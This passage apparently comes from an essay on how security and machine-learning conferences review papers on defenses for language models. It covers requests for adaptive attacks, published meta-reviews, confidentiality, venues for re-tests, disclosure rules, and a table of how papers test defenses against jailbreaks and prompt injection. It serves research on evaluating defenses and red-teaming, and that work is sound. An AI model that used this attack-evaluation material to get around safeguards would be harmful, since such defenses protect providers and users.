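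USENIX Security dropped major revisions for 2026. If its reviewers like a paper but doubt its tests, they can ask the authors to narrow the claim and discuss the limitations, which would often be enough to make the paper accurate. If they think the claim is worthless without testing against a better attack, they have to reject the paper, and the authors can't resubmit it to the next cycle of the same year's conference.

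IEEE S&P is even stricter, and a rejected paper can't be resubmitted until a year after its original submission. For 2027, it allows new material in a rebuttal only for papers assigned to an interactive rebuttal, and only if the reviewers explicitly request it, so a reviewer who wants an adaptive attack has to ask for one.

NeurIPS tells reviewers who want more experiments to explain which question each one would answer, and to remember that authors may not have the computing power to run a large one quickly. A request for an adaptive attack easily meets the first condition, because the result could overturn the paper's main claim. Computing power is a bigger problem, although testing a defense on 50 harmful requests can be enough to show that it is weak.

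Under NeurIPS rules, reviewers also generally can't reject a paper because it compares badly with work that came out after March 1, 2026. An author might use this rule to excuse not using a newly published attack program, but it doesn't excuse leaving out an adaptive attack, which the author would have to design for the new defense anyway.

When a reviewer requests an attack, the authors have a strong incentive to report that it failed, because they are close to acceptance and a successful attack could lead to rejection. The reviewer may have only a few lines of text from which to judge how hard they tried. A good request would therefore also include the same attack's results on the undefended model, the number of attempts, and the code.

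### Reviews that readers can see

Each paper accepted at S&P includes a meta-review of fewer than 500 words, which gives the committee's remaining concerns and its reasons for accepting the paper. The authors may add a reply with the same word limit. A shepherd, the committee member who oversees the final version, removes any concern that the authors have adequately addressed.

This could work well for defense papers. The committee could accept a promising method and state in the published file that nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. Readers would see the warning next to the low attack success rate. The authors would also have a reason to run the missing test, since that would remove the concern.

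IEEE S&P apparently published meta-reviews for its 2024 symposium, which accepted Sabre, since it refers to its 2024 website for the reasons behind the practice. Meta-reviews include only problems that the committee noticed, so an impossible accuracy figure won't be listed as a concern if reviewers don't recognize it.

NeurIPS and ICML publish the full reviews of accepted papers, and NeurIPS also publishes the discussion. ICML reviewers have to explain in writing whether the authors' reply changed their opinion. Someone could use these records to find out how often reviewers ask for adaptive attacks, how often authors provide them, and what happens to the scores. There doesn't seem to be a published count of this kind.

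Such a count would make reviewers look more lenient than they are, because both conferences publish the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. A researcher could easily find papers that were accepted after a reviewer complained about weak attacks, but would miss many that were rejected for that reason.

Confidentiality also means that attacks found during review may never become public. Suppose a reviewer breaks a submitted defense and the committee rejects the paper. If the reviews stay private, the authors can send the same paper to another conference, where the reviewers won't know about the attack. The first reviewer can't publish the attack either, at least until the paper becomes public. Private review is normal in science and has good reasons behind it, but here it hides the strongest kind of evidence against a defense, because a working attack is much harder to dismiss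 than an opinion.

### Where re-tests can be published

Much of what researchers know about failed defenses comes from people who attacked them after publication. But conferences that prize originality may be reluctant to accept a paper that uses known techniques to break someone else's method.

USENIX invited replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results" for 2026 but stopped taking them for 2027. Researchers can still submit a re-test as an ordinary paper or as a systematization of knowledge, which analyzes a whole area of research. A broad re-test of a dozen defenses would fit the second category, but a short paper showing that one defense doesn't work would be harder to get accepted.

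ACM CCS does not accept systematization papers. It prefers attacks that work across models and treats collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes" as out of scope. The rule is presumably meant to exclude papers that merely list a few successful jailbreaks. It could also count against a tailored attack on a single defense, or a careful human red-teaming study, since people who attack a model by hand work largely by trial and error. Authors could reduce that risk by identifying a general fault in the original evaluation, as Schwinn and Geisler did for Circuit Breakers.

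NDSS welcomes systematization papers and mentions new experiments that replicate and compare earlier solutions. That covers most of what a re-test does.

Re-tests could be submitted to two NeurIPS tracks. The main track has a category for negative results, but NeurIPS wants them to be surprising and to contradict a widely held view. After so many broken defenses, reviewers may not find another one surprising. The evaluations and datasets track is a better fit. NeurIPS lists auditing and stress-testing earlier evaluations as a type of contribution to that track, and counts exposing how those evaluations fail as original work. The track also has a category that includes red-teaming by people, for which reviewers check that the authors paid participants fairly and had appropriate ethical approval.

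Ethics rules add some work for anyone who attacks a live product. USENIX expects researchers to tell the responsible company about a vulnerability as soon as they find it, unless they have a convincing reason to wait, and to weigh the risks before violating a service's terms of use. IEEE S&P requires disclosure by the rebuttal deadline. These rules are reasonable and add little work when the target is an academic defense that nobody uses. When the target is a commercial model, the provider may still suspend the account of a researcher who follows them.

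### What published papers do

Researchers can adopt a norm without a written rule, as those who worked on image classifiers largely had by 2020. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many language-model defense papers include an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues, who know the literature well, have a low opinion of the testing in these papers, but this is expert judgment rather than a measurement.

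The broadest related survey is *Chasing Shadows*, a NDSS 2026 paper about common mistakes in security research that uses language models. It found at least one of nine pitfalls in each of the 72 papers it examined, and those papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. The nine include leaks of test data into training, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and vague descriptions of the model used. Missing adaptive attacks aren't on the list, and many of the papers don't propose defenses. The survey therefore shows that peer review lets many avoidable mistakes through, but it doesn't measure how many defense papers lack a proper adaptive attack.

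Practice also varies by type of defense. Papers on safeguards against harmful fine-tuning still mostly use fixed attacks that are not tailored to the safeguard. Attacks that change during the test have become more common in work on prompt injection, partly because programs such as AutoDojo are free to use.

The word "adaptive" has spread faster than the practice. Papers use it for tests in which the attacker knew very different things.

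| Test | What changed during the test | What the attacker had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| *A Layered Input-Output Defense* | A program rewrote its prompts | The model's replies |
| *CoDeL*, using AutoDojo | A program wrote new injections in each round | Results so far and general descriptions of common defenses |
| *APEX* | The authors optimized three existing attacks separately for each defense | Results against that particular defense |
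| Original test of JBShield | Not described in detail | Not described in detail |
| Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent | People designed an injection to get around the defense | The design of the defense |

Only the last test clearly meets the strict definition, and its attack was probably weak. Readers therefore can't tell from the label what the attacker knew or how strong the attack was. Optimizing an attack separately for each defense, as in *APEX*, goes well beyond rerunning old prompts but falls short of designing an attack for that defense.

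Some authors now say what their tests leave out. *AlcaTRAz* and *RAISED*, for example, both limit their claims to fixed attacks. Both teams evidently expected readers to ask about adaptive attacks, which suggests that the norm influences how some authors word their claims even when they don't test against them.

A conference could build on this with few procedural changes. CCS already requires a threat model unless authors justify leaving it out, and it could apply the same rule to adaptive attacks. Authors would either describe what their attacker knew, how they adapted the attack to the defense and what resources they used, or explain why they had no such attack and limit their claim accordingly. Some would make only a half-hearted attempt, as happened with many classifier defenses, but reviewers would have a description to question instead of just the word "adaptive".
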